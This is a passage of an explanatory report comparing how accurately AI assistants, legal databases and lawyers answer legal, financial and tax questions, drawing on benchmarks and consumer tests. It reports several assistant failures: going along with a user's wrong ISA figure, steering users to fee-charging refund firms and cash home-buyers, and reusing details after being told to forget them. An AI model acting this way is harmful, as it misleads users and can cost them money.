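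GPT-5.4's verdict on the whole answer matched the attorneys' majority verdict for 39 of 45 answers (86.7%). The attorneys agreed with each other at a similar rate, 87.9%, but 45 answers is a small sample. GPT-5.4 was slightly stricter than the attorneys overall, so the published scores may be a little low.

### Newer models

The paper covers models released between February and June 2026. Drozdov and colleagues also keep a live leaderboard, which uses only the 208 questions in their private test set. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 led it with 115 correct answers (55.29%), and earned 90.58% of the marks with partial credit. By 5 November the top score had risen by one correct answer, to 55.77%.

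The rise from 42.9% is probably mostly real progress, since the team split the questions into sets with a similar mix of topics and difficulty. The leaderboard describes Claude Opus 5 as the single best model because it scored about six points higher than Claude Fable 5. That lead was 12 of the 208 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the ranking is less certain than the leaderboard suggests.

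Family law was still the hardest area in August, although Claude Opus 5 got 9 of the 22 family questions fully right. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score in health law, 80%. Every model still did worse on questions that involved reconciling authorities.

### What the scores can show about ordinary use

These scores don't apply directly to someone typing a question into ChatGPT, because the test conditions were closer to deep research mode than to an ordinary reply. The models had custom tools, including a case-law database, and worked far longer than a chat user normally waits. Claude Opus 5 took about 31 minutes per question, and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 77 minutes, at a cost of more than $21.

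The questions also came with the relevant facts, the state and often the date. A tenant who writes one sentence about a deposit supplies much less, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would ask for the rest. But a tenant's question may also be much easier than a dispute over finance leases. Models could therefore be more or less reliable for tenants than they are on the benchmark, and there is no good way to work out which.

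All the questions are in English and about US law, and each model answered each one only once. The eight areas do not include tax, and there is no separate category for housing or employment, which people often ask about.

### Other tests by legal experts

Scores depend heavily on the type of question. The leading model on Vals AI's *LegalBench* page scored 88.56% in October 2026, but LegalBench consists of self-contained legal reasoning tasks, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can find the governing law itself.

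Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, has built tests closer to legal practice. Its Legal Agent Benchmark also uses all-pass scoring but supplies the documents, so it doesn't test open research. Its BigLaw Bench: Research lets models search the web for US case law. According to *Harvey AI Launches BigLaw Bench Research to Test Legal AI Limits* (Anderson, 2026), this test focuses on problems that leading models can't yet solve reliably, so it is useful for measuring progress, but a score on it would understate accuracy on typical questions.

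Some tests give more weight to missing facts. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) introduces SG-LegalClarify, which is meant to measure both legal reasoning and whether a model recognises that a question is ambiguous. It covers 1,860 scenarios in ten areas of Singapore law. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, developed it with a Singapore government agency and evaluated 19 models on it.

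Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* has 262 expert-written questions from seven types of user, including employers and university advisers. In October 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, met 75.4% of the criteria on average and gave a fully correct answer to 26.3% of the questions. Every model was better at explaining general rules than at applying them to the person asking. Models that asked the user more questions earned credit for finding facts, but their legal guidance was no better.

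Web search raised the average score by 10.4 points on employers' questions and by at most 6.0 points on those from any other type of user. Search helped most with new policy. Models met 64.0% of the criteria on established law but 7.3% of those on rules from 2025 and 2026, and the best model with web search met 43.1% of the criteria on recent rules. Vals AI concludes that no model is good enough to trust with immigration guidance.

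The test closest to the tenant's situation, run by Vals AI with NextLadder Ventures, measured how well AI models help people with civil legal problems. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026), the developers worked with legal-aid experts to write 252 scenarios under the law of six US states. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the 23 models could search the web and ask follow-up questions. An automated judge graded the conversations, giving partial credit. The best model, Qwen 3.8 Max, met 76.37% of the criteria, and none reached the 80% threshold Vals AI had set for a dependable first contact.

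The models met 78–87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30–50% of those for identifying a specific service, such as a local legal-aid office or a court's self-help centre. Most of the models referred people to national directories instead, leaving them to work out which organisation covers their area. Someone facing eviction may need the local office's phone number more than a better explanation of the statute, and a web search ought to find it.

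## Comparisons of ChatGPT, legal databases and lawyers

Lawyers mostly do their research in subscription databases. The two largest are Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters, and Lexis, owned by LexisNexis. They hold statutes and court decisions, with warnings on decisions that are no longer good law. Both companies now sell AI tools that answer questions from their collections. If those tools are much more accurate than an assistant searching the open web, many of the assistant's mistakes probably come from its sources. Otherwise, better sources alone won't prevent those mistakes.

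### The 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw

Magesh and colleagues tested the tools in spring 2024 and published the final results in 2025. They registered their 202 questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some from practice bar exams. Seventy depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

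Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. GPT-4, which had no search tool, hallucinated on 43%. The remaining answers were incomplete. Without them, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and an answer counted as hallucinated if it contained even one false statement. At its error rate per word, Lexis+ AI would hallucinate in about 31% of its answers if they were as long as Westlaw's, so length explains perhaps half of the gap between the two hallucination rates.

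The tools usually linked to real documents and then misdescribed them. For example, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the case in which the state's Supreme Court had struck it down. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and poor retrieval to 20%, so the tool often retrieved suitable documents but misinterpreted them. For Lexis+ AI, poor retrieval was the most common cause, at 47%.

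Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh's team suspected that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a warning flag. If so, this safeguard removed the links that users most needed to check.

In this 2024 test, systems that used two of the best legal collections available still made frequent errors. None of the systems searched the open web, so the test can't show whether a legal database is more reliable than the open web.

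### The companies' replies and later products

The first version of the study covered a different Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on how-to guides rather than cases and statutes. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that critics called the comparison unfair, and that the researchers had asked three times for access to the main Westlaw tool without success. Thomson Reuters then gave them access. The main tool was accurate about twice as often as the guide-based one, but it also hallucinated about twice as often, because it attempted far more of the questions.

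In June 2024 Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, replied that the company's own tests had found an accuracy of about 90%. For those tests, two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

Unusual question types can't explain the whole difference. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% of the 202 questions, or about 67. If it had been 90% accurate on the 150 general, jurisdictional and time-specific questions, it would have made at most 15 errors there, so it would have had to hallucinate on all 52 of the others. But 22 of those 52 had false premises, which the tool handled well. A better explanation may be that customers ask easier questions of the same types. Magesh's team deliberately wrote hard ones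 and didn't present their rates as an estimate for everyday use. Outsiders can't check the 90% figure without the company's questions and grades.

LexisNexis objected that the tests predated an upgrade in late April 2024. It also maintained that its linked citations were "hallucination-free", which is true only in that the links lead to real documents.

Both companies have since changed their products a good deal, so the 17% and 33% figures apply to versions that lawyers no longer use. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal Monthly Insider* (2026) describes a version of Westlaw with its own Deep Research mode, and Thomson Reuters (2026) announced in August that it had trained its own language model. According to The Legal Wire's *What's behind the Lexis+ with Protégé expansion* (2026), LexisNexis expanded its current product in October so that lawyers can use one prompt box for legal content,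 news, court dockets, their firm's own knowledge and verification.

Some earlier problems persisted after 2024. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a US public defender complained that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that don't support the stated point. In the defender's example, a tool answering a question about temporary insanity in Missouri misdescribed the case it cited. This is one lawyer's experience, so it can't show how often the problem occurs.

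Thomson Reuters also has its own benchmark. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) describes experienced attorneys reviewing the company's product on 50 complex tasks. Magesh's team had argued that vendors' tests are a step forward but no substitute for independent ones.

### ChatGPT against three legal products and a law firm

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) comes much closer to comparing a legal database with the open web. It covers ChatGPT with web search, three smaller legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers. Six large US law firms helped write 200 questions on federal and state law, and Vals dropped one because of a wording error. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product or person had written them.

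Accuracy made up half of the score, authoritativeness (the quality of the cited sources) 40%, and appropriateness (whether a lawyer could pass the answer on as it stood) 10%. Counsel Stack scored 78%, Alexi 77%, Midpage 76%, ChatGPT 74% and the lawyers 69%. Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) gives the separate scores:

| | Accuracy | Authoritativeness | Appropriateness |
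|---|---|---|---|
| Legal products (average) | 80% | 76% | 70% |
| ChatGPT | 80% | 70% | 67% |
| Lawyers | 71% | 68% | 60% |

ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products but scored about three points lower overall, mostly because of its citations. It scored six points lower on authoritativeness, which made up 40% of the overall score and so accounts for 2.4 points of the gap. The ranking of the four products is less certain, because their scores on the 199 questions were within four points of each other and the order could easily change with a different set of questions.

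Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with a correct conclusion could earn two despite minor errors or omissions. An accuracy score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that four in five answers were right. Answers could also get two out of three points for their sources while citing law that had since been amended or superseded. These scores can't be compared with the all-pass scores that Drozdov and colleagues report.

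### Where each did best

The legal products cited better sources than ChatGPT on every type of question except those requiring the latest guidance or information. Vals attributes this exception to ChatGPT's access to the open web, since legal products often search only their own databases.

One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The law firms' answer, dated March 2025, was three, but Colorado's rule was due to end on 1 July, and Vals collected the responses during the first three weeks of July. ChatGPT correctly identified the two states whose rules were still in force, while none of the legal products found all three states or mentioned Colorado. But ChatGPT cited an article and no primary authority, so a reader would still have had to find the law.

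Web search didn't always help with recent material. When asked for the 2025–26 campaign contribution limits, ChatGPT didn't attempt an answer and suggested checking the Federal Election Commission's website. All three legal products answered correctly, although some cited weaker sources than the official notice. In all, ChatGPT and Midpage each failed to find the right documents for eight questions, and Midpage gave no response to three others for technical reasons.

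The lawyers beat the AI products on four of the ten types of question, mainly where the answer depended on context or judgement. One question was whether California law gives a remedy when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers understood that this meant a sale of securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80% because they answered it as a real estate question, cited the wrong provisions, or both.

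The AI products outscored the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 percentage points. Where the lawyers scored higher, their average lead was nine points. For example, the lawyers scored 18% on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over non-profit organisations, because they gave the basic rule and left out the exceptions. The AI products covered the exceptions and scored 80–100%.

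### How good the lawyers' baseline was

The lawyers all came from one US firm and had experience doing research for clients. They had two weeks to answer the same questions as the AI products, with the same instructions, and could use any resource except generative AI. LawSites' *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the lawyers averaged about 23 minutes per question.

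The lawyers' scores are a fair measure of a competent lawyer working quickly, and probably a low estimate of what a lawyer can do for a paying client. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* notes that the lawyers had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send weak answers back. Vals also notes that they wrote shorter answers, which may have lost them marks for points in the reference answer that they knew but didn't mention. They received fewer zeros than the AI products, so a client who needs a short, correct conclusion might rank them higher than the scores do.

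The lawyers also could not ask follow-up questions, though asking them is one of the main things a lawyer does for someone like the tenant with the deposit dispute. And the questions came with instructions such as "Search California primary law", which removed most of the difficulty of choosing a jurisdiction.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, describes another study that favored AI, in which law professors generally preferred AI answers on contract law to those of other professors. The review rightly adds that preferring an answer isn't the same as finding it reliable.

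### The missing market leaders

None of the three largest legal research platforms appears in the results. LawSites reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and that vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying that the study wasn't designed for enterprise products. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that LexisNexis pulled out of every task except legal research in a previous Vals study. When legal research became a separate study, LexisNexis was absent from that too.

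The rules let companies withdraw before publication, so a product with a poor score could disappear from the results. The published average for legal products may therefore be too high, although outsiders don't know the missing scores. Vals also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

Smaller tests offer some evidence on the absent products. LawSites' *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) describes how three law librarians tried Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and vLex's Vincent AI on three research scenarios. It reports that all three products handled basic questions but were sometimes inconsistent. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, describes tests by Professor Peoples in which Claude had the highest total score and Lexis+ AI the lowest, though the order varied by task. Neither set of tests is large enough to rank the products.

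### Fifty-state surveys

Every participant in the Vals study struggled with the only question that called for a survey of all fifty states. Counsel Stack timed out, and Alexi relied on a secondary source. ChatGPT and the lawyers got the substance right but cited poor sources.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested this kind of task on a much larger scale and included the two market leaders, Westlaw and Lexis. Both advertise AI tools that can survey the law of all fifty states in minutes. The test used LaborBench, a set of 1,647 yes/no questions about unemployment insurance in the different states. The answers come from a comparison that a team of attorneys at the US Department of Labor spends more than six months compiling each year.

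The third system was STARA, a research tool that some of the same Stanford researchers had helped build. It splits each state's code into provisions and attaches the definitions and cross-references that each one depends on. A keyword filter then narrows the search, and a language model decides which provisions answer the question. Answering one question for all fifty states takes about 3.3 hours, or around 50 minutes with four tasks running at once.

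Accuracy alone hides what kind of mistake a tool makes, so the researchers also measured precision and recall. These differ from the citation measures with the same names:

precision = correct "yes" answers / all "yes" answers the tool gave

recall = correct "yes" answers / all questions whose right answer is "yes"

One question was which states have an alternative way of counting earnings for people who don't qualify for benefits under the standard one. The Department of Labor listed 38. Westlaw answered yes for 49 states, including 37 of the 38 (97% recall, 76% precision), so a lawyer using it would have had to remove 12 wrong states. Lexis+ AI named 19 states, of which 15 were on the list (39% recall, 79% precision), so a lawyer using it would have missed 23 of the 38.

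The results for the whole benchmark followed the same pattern:

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Only half of Westlaw's "yes" answers were right. The error counts imply that the right answer was "yes" for about 40% of the questions, so a tool that always answered "no" would have scored about 60%, close to both commercial products. (The paper uses a baseline of 50%, for always answering "yes", which is hard to reconcile with those counts.)

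Westlaw's errors also took a lot of work to check. When asked whether Alaska can deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, it answered yes and cited four real provisions. None of them gave the state that power, and one was about child support.

### Limits on the length of a question

Westlaw's poor result may be partly due to its limit on question length. Its survey tool accepted only 300 characters, while Lexis+ AI accepted 5,000. A question about farm workers came with more than 1,500 characters of definitions, which the researchers had to cut to a couple of sentences for Westlaw. In one of the paper's two examples, the Westlaw version is about gross misconduct instead of drug testing, although this may be a mistake in the paper and not in the test.

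Customers faced the same limit, because it was part of the product. The scores are therefore a reasonable measure of how well the survey tool worked, but a poor measure of how well Westlaw's model could read a statute. Length can't fully explain the commercial tools' poor results, because Lexis+ AI received every question in full and still missed 71% of the provisions.

When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI 24 of the questions for three states at a time instead of all fifty, half of the answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. The sample is small, but the result suggests that users will get more accurate answers if they ask about their own state rather than the whole country.

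### Errors in the answer key

STARA's score rose to 92% after the researchers corrected for mistakes that government attorneys had made in the answer key. At first, 181 of STARA's "yes" answers were marked wrong. The researchers checked each one against the statutes and found that in 135 cases STARA was right and the Department of Labor had missed a provision. Michigan had nine such omissions in 31 questions. Many of the omissions were about when a state can waive repayment of benefits it paid by mistake.

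Of the other 46 answers, 44 contained reasoning errors and two cited the wrong state. Many of these reasoning errors involved expired rules that remain in the code. For example, STARA returned a Michigan formula that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. The question didn't specify whether to include expired rules.

The researchers made this full check only for STARA. For the commercial products, they rechecked only the "yes" answers that had appeared wrong on three sample questions, and found that 5 of Westlaw's 47 and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 were right. STARA's 92% is therefore not directly comparable with Westlaw's 58% and Lexis+ AI's 64%, because the three figures don't come from the same corrected answer key.

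Fully correcting the answer key would probably not change the ranking. Even if Westlaw had answered "yes" to all 135 questions with known omissions, its accuracy would rise by only about eight points, to 66%. Lexis+ AI had 97 apparent false "yes" answers, so it could gain about four points at most. It could also lose points, because its "no" answers would be marked wrong wherever it had missed the same provision as the attorneys. The commercial products may have found other provisions that both STARA and the attorneys missed, but nobody has checked.

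STARA's 92% may be slightly too high. The researchers didn't recheck states where both STARA and the key listed no such provision, so any provision missing from both still counts in STARA's favour.

Against the corrected key, the attorneys' own answers would also score about 92%, since they got at least 135 of the 1,647 wrong. A perfect tool would have scored no more than that against the original key. More generally, if a tool's true accuracy is *a*, a share *e* of a yes/no key is wrong, and the two sets of errors are independent, then:

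measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 8% of the answer key wrong, a tool that is actually 60% accurate scores about 58%, while one that is 92% accurate scores about 85%. Errors in the key therefore lower the scores of strong tools much more than those of weak ones. As AI models improve, a growing share of their apparent mistakes will be mistakes in the key.

One way to guard against flaws in the answer key is to let graders use their own judgement where a reference answer is incomplete, as Vals did. Errors in the key do more harm under all-pass grading, because one wrong criterion fails every answer that gets the law right. Rechecking the key wherever a strong model disagrees with it would catch many of these errors, provided that the checkers do this for every model compared.

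## Consumer tests of everyday legal and money questions

Lawyers' benchmarks usually supply the facts and the jurisdiction, which ordinary users often leave out. Consumer organisations test the apps people use with everyday questions, so they also catch mistakes caused by how a question is asked. Which? has run two such tests in the UK.

### The two Which? investigations

In September 2025 Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. This produced 228 responses, because Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared for only 28 of the questions. The researchers used a UK internet connection and reset a virtual computer between runs so that one question couldn't affect the next. Experts, including staff from the organisation's money and legal helplines, marked the responses for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical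 responsibility, which covered warnings such as advice to see a professional.

In 2026 Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 questions about personal finance. Josh Wilson, the data journalist who ran the test, describes it in Rowe's *Can AI replace financial advice?*, a Which? podcast. Wilson chose questions that many people search for online and installed a fresh browser for each question. Specialists then marked every answer out of 20 on each of five criteria. This test added honesty as a criterion and combined relevance and usefulness into one.

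| Tool | Overall score, 2025 | Overall score, 2026 | Accuracy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | Not tested | Not tested |

In 2026 the tools did best on questions with simple answers found on many websites, such as how much the state pension is worth. They were also fairly good at asking for missing facts. When Wilson asked how much a person could borrow for a mortgage, all five tools asked about salary, and ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity also asked about the deposit.

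### How to read the scores

The Star's *'Glaring errors'* (2026) wrongly presents the overall scores from the first test as percentages of "correct answers", and its figures differ by up to a point from those Which? published. In the 2026 test, accuracy made up a fifth of the overall score, so an answer with no marks for accuracy could in principle get 80 out of 100. Perplexity finished almost nine points behind Gemini, and half of that gap came from ethical responsibility, where Perplexity scored 47% and Gemini 69%.

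The separate accuracy scores are also averages of marks, so they don't show how often a user would get a wrong answer. Gemini's 67% could come from ten perfect answers and five that earned no marks, or from fifteen answers that each lost about a third of the marks. Which? published examples of errors but no count of wrong answers.

The test had only 15 questions, so one answer that drops from full marks to none lowers a tool's accuracy score by 6.7 points. Gemini's lead over ChatGPT was nine points, so different marks on two answers could have reversed it. Perplexity came first in 2025 and joint last in 2026, but the questions and criteria had changed, so the fall in rank isn't good evidence that Perplexity got worse.

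Some of the criticism is as much about prudence as about law. For example, Gemini advised a customer to withhold money from a builder who had done a bad job. Which? recommends against this because it can deadlock the dispute and may breach the contract, though another expert might disagree. Which? also sells its own money guidance, so it has some stake in how well free chatbots perform.

### False premises

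Each of the four subject areas in the first test included a question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. One asked how to invest "my £25k annual Isa allowance". An ISA is a tax-free savings or investment account, and the annual allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and advised on investing the full £25,000, which could have led the user to break HMRC's rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

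ChatGPT gave the right allowance in a separate trial, where the question didn't contain a wrong one. A writer for Which? asked it where to put a lump sum of £25,000. It suggested putting £20,000 in a cash ISA, which it correctly gave as the annual limit, and the rest in an instant-access account. The two tests may have used different versions of ChatGPT, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if a model can state a rule and still fail to correct a user who gets it wrong, better information alone won't prevent the mistake. Users are also unlikely to notice the mistake, because the answer agrees with what they already believe.

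### Expired rules and defunct services

When Wilson asked how to calculate capital gains tax, Copilot and Google AI Overviews gave rates that had not applied since October 2024. At the old rate, the taxpayer in the earlier share example would pay £400 too little. ChatGPT sent a user looking for a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. That user would soon discover the mistake, but the taxpayer might not learn of the underpayment until HMRC questioned the return.

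The tools had even more trouble with savings rates, which can change within a week or two. ChatGPT recommended a product that didn't exist, Copilot quoted inaccurate rates, and the other tools couldn't identify the best rates. Wilson suggested to Rowe that chatbots struggle to tell the latest information from slightly older pages. But Copilot did mention an upcoming cut to the ISA allowance when Wilson asked how many ISAs a person could invest in.

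Users could lose more money when an assistant gives an out-of-date or invented regulatory status for a company. In a test by the commercial site PsyFi Money, reported by the technology news site DIGIT, Claude wrongly said that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was registered with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. Binance had been under an order since 2021 to stop regulated activities in the UK.

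### Answers for the wrong country or person

Wilson named the UK in many of the questions but deliberately left it out of one about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all included information irrelevant to a UK customer. ChatGPT and Gemini wrote that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited US websites. UK insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years, so a customer who relied on the shorter period might fail to declare one. A request for investment tips also produced answers centred on the US. Wilson found the answers much better when the question specified the UK.

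Laughlin reports that the tools often overlooked differences between the UK's nations, particularly on legal questions. Which? sensibly recommends naming the nation in the question, rather than just the UK, but a tenant in Glasgow would first have to know that Scotland has its own rules on deposits.

A tool can also find a real rule and apply it to the wrong people. ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine border checks between them. The requirement applies to people travelling on a visa, which most UK tourists don't need. When asked about slow broadband, ChatGPT, Google AI Overviews and Meta AI all missed that only some providers have signed a voluntary code on speeds. Google AI Overviews and Meta AI then wrongly told users they could leave any provider's contract without a penalty. Gemini, Google's other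 tool in the test, didn't make this mistake.

### Forum threads, videos and advertisements

In a survey Which? ran alongside its first test, 34% of respondents believed that AI draws on authoritative sources, but the tools often cited much weaker ones. When Wilson asked about reducing a council tax bill, ChatGPT linked to a discussion on Reddit, a forum where anyone can post. Google AI Overviews cited an Instagram reel when asked how many ISAs a person can invest in, and a US-based enthusiast's YouTube video promoting shares when asked how to invest.

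The tools didn't always use the good sources they found. In reply to one travel question, Copilot listed Which? as a source but ignored its advice in favour of other research.

Some answers directed users to commercial services. When Which? asked about tax codes and refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity presented links to tax-refund firms alongside HMRC's free service. Which? describes these firms as notorious for high fees and has seen reports that some submit fraudulent claims. Copilot answered a question about selling a home quickly with an advertisement for a company that buys homes for cash, often for less than the market price. Users who follow such links can lose money even if the rest of the answer is correct.

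### The companies' replies

Google objected that 15 queries are not a representative sample, which is a good reason to doubt the scores and the ranking. If an error appeared in the answer to one of 15 randomly chosen questions, its true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 32% (the 95% confidence interval). But the small sample doesn't excuse the errors, which came up in answers to some of the money questions people search for most.

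Wilson argues that if Which? can get a bad answer, anyone can, and that even one bad answer in 10 or 20 would do enormous harm because so many people use these tools. This argument is a good reason to take the examples seriously, but the test is too small to show that bad answers are that common.

OpenAI responded to the second test by saying that ChatGPT had given different results in the company's own tests with search enabled. Which? doesn't specify the search setting, so ChatGPT may have answered some questions without searching. However, it linked to Reddit and cited US websites, so it almost certainly searched for at least some answers. Google AI Overviews, which always summarises search results, still gave expired tax rates. OpenAI didn't claim that its different results were correct. Some difference between runs is normal, since Pu and colleagues found that ChatGPT mostly cited different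 pages when asked the same health question repeatedly.

The point about search is more useful as advice to users than as a defence of the product. People who don't know about the setting get the app's default behaviour, which is what a test of default settings measures.

OpenAI also pointed to newer models, GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-5.5 in 2026. Newer models probably do make fewer mistakes. *Most AI Financial Advice Is "Wrong"* (Shibli, 2026), an Arabic news article on a study by the UK company Saturn, reports that newer models did better than earlier ones. But after GPT-5's release, the second Which? test again found outdated rules and weak sources. Which? would need to repeat the same questions to show how much the tools had improved.

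Microsoft and Google recommended checking the information, and Microsoft added that Copilot doesn't replace professional advice. Users can check an answer if it links to a current official page, but they can't confirm a council tax rule from a Reddit thread. Meta didn't comment on the first test, and Perplexity gave no substantive reply about either test.

### The Saturn study

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026), published in September, reports a much larger test of 18 models on 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that Saturn asked each question five times and that the 17 models still in use had an average failure rate of 57%.

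Saturn passed an answer only if it covered every required point, including warnings and deadlines. Models failed 46% of the easiest questions, which required no calculation, and 88% of the hardest, which combined several tax rules. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning did best, but it still failed 39% of questions overall and 67% of hard ones.

At least 55% of the failures were incomplete answers, while 6.1% were fabricated rules and 2.3% were out-of-date guidance, so the 57% failure rate is not the share of answers that contained a false statement. If Saturn gave each failure only one label, about 3.5% of all answers failed for inventing a rule and 1.3% for using outdated guidance. An invented rule in one answer out of 29 is still a serious problem.

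Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* describes a mistake by Claude Haiku 4.5 on pension tax that could have led to a £17,500 charge from HMRC. Other answers prioritised high-interest debts over rent and council tax, which could put someone at risk of eviction.

Saturn has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI software to financial advisers, whose services compete with free chatbots, and its chief executive wants the FCA to regulate AI advice. It also set the pass criteria, which strongly affect an all-pass score.

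Neither Saturn's public summary nor Randall's account indicates whether the models could search the web. Labels such as "ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (max)" look more like API settings than options in a consumer app, and a tester using the API may have to turn search on. This is only weak evidence that search was off, but without a clear answer, the 57% can't be used as an error rate for assistants with web search.

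NextLadder Ventures' *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026) reports that AI models also left out important details in a separate benchmark of financial advice. NextLadder produced the benchmark with Vals AI, its partner on the test of civil legal problems.

### Other countries and real users

Consumer tests from other countries add little evidence about current accuracy. The Australian consumer group CHOICE asked chatbots four questions about financial hardship soon after Gemini launched. In 2024, consumer organisations around the world asked the same chatbots the same questions and got very different results, according to CPRC, an Australian consumer research centre. The questions were about a child's medicine and consumer policy, so the results don't show how accurate the chatbots were on each country's law. In the United States, five staff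 members at the personal finance site Money graded the answers that ChatGPT's o3 model and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to 25 questions, but newer models have since replaced both.

Questions written by testers may also differ from those of real users. In a study described by MIT Sloan, 1,000 adults wrote their own requests for spending and investment advice, and the advice improved when the researchers used more structured prompts. Which? mostly asked short questions in a clean browser, so people who explain their circumstances and ask follow-up questions may get better answers than its scores suggest. People who forget to mention their country may get worse answers, since Wilson usually included it.

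*How reliable is AI when it comes to consumer law?* (last updated April 2026), from Western Australia's consumer regulator, Consumer Protection WA, describes a few recent complaints that relied on incorrect AI statements of the law. One came from a person who had dropped a phone off a boat into the ocean and was told by an AI tool that they had a right to a replacement. The regulator hears only from people who contact it, so these cases can't show how common such mistakes are.

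## Tests of tax answers and tax calculations

A tax question can involve three tasks. The first is looking up a rule, such as the standard deduction for 2025. The second is applying a rule to a particular person, such as a student who earned money in one US state and studied in another. The third is computing a tax bill, which takes many lookups and applications in a fixed order, with each result feeding into the next. The expired capital gains rates in the Which? test were lookup errors. Charging the Scottish taxpayer in the earlier share example 24% on the whole gain would be an application error.

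In most published tests, assistants are good at looking up well-established rules. The better reasoning models also compute accurately when given the law and all the facts. They make more mistakes when they have to notice that a rule has changed or find out which facts matter.

### Exam questions and personal advice

The US personal finance site NerdWallet tested chatbots on tax questions for the 2026 filing season, as Woock describes in *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*. Three staff members each put the same seven questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity, which produced 63 transcripts. Three questions came from an IRS practice quiz for enrolled agents, tax advisers whom the IRS licenses. The other four were open-ended, such as what a first-time filer needs to do. The testers had a fictional person's details for each question but revealed them only if the chatbot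 asked.

All three chatbots got nearly all the quiz questions right, though Woock doesn't give the number of mistakes. The quiz is public, so the models may have seen it in training. Each question also has a single correct answer, so the question has to include the facts the answer depends on.

The assistant made more errors on the open-ended questions. In some chats it gave a standard deduction that was wrong by nearly $3,000, said a new Tesla qualified for a tax credit that had already ended, or said that $10,000 of overtime pay wasn't deductible when it was. Congress had changed all three rules in July 2025. But it raised the standard deduction for a single filer by only $750, so the wrong figure probably predated even the one Congress replaced, or was meant for a different type of filer.

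Other mistakes concerned the user's circumstances. Chatbots told testers to file in the wrong state, apparently because of the location of the testers' internet connection, and assumed they were filing as single. One didn't tell a first-time filer about the 15 April deadline. Testers began each chat by telling the assistant to forget earlier conversations, but it still used details from them. The test probably exaggerates this problem because few real users change identity with every question, although people do move house, marry and share accounts.

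NerdWallet graded the answers from 1 to 5 on several criteria but published no scores, so its test gives no error rate. One criterion was whether the advice resembled NerdWallet's own views, and the site earns money from companies whose products it features. NerdWallet used the default version of each chatbot. Perplexity is built around web search, but ChatGPT and Gemini may have answered some questions without searching the web.

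Woock expects tax software or an accountant to catch most of these errors before anyone files a return. That seems right for obvious mistakes, such as the wrong state. Bad tax planning advice is more dangerous because, as Woock notes, it can take years to surface.

### The 2024 test of tax software chatbots

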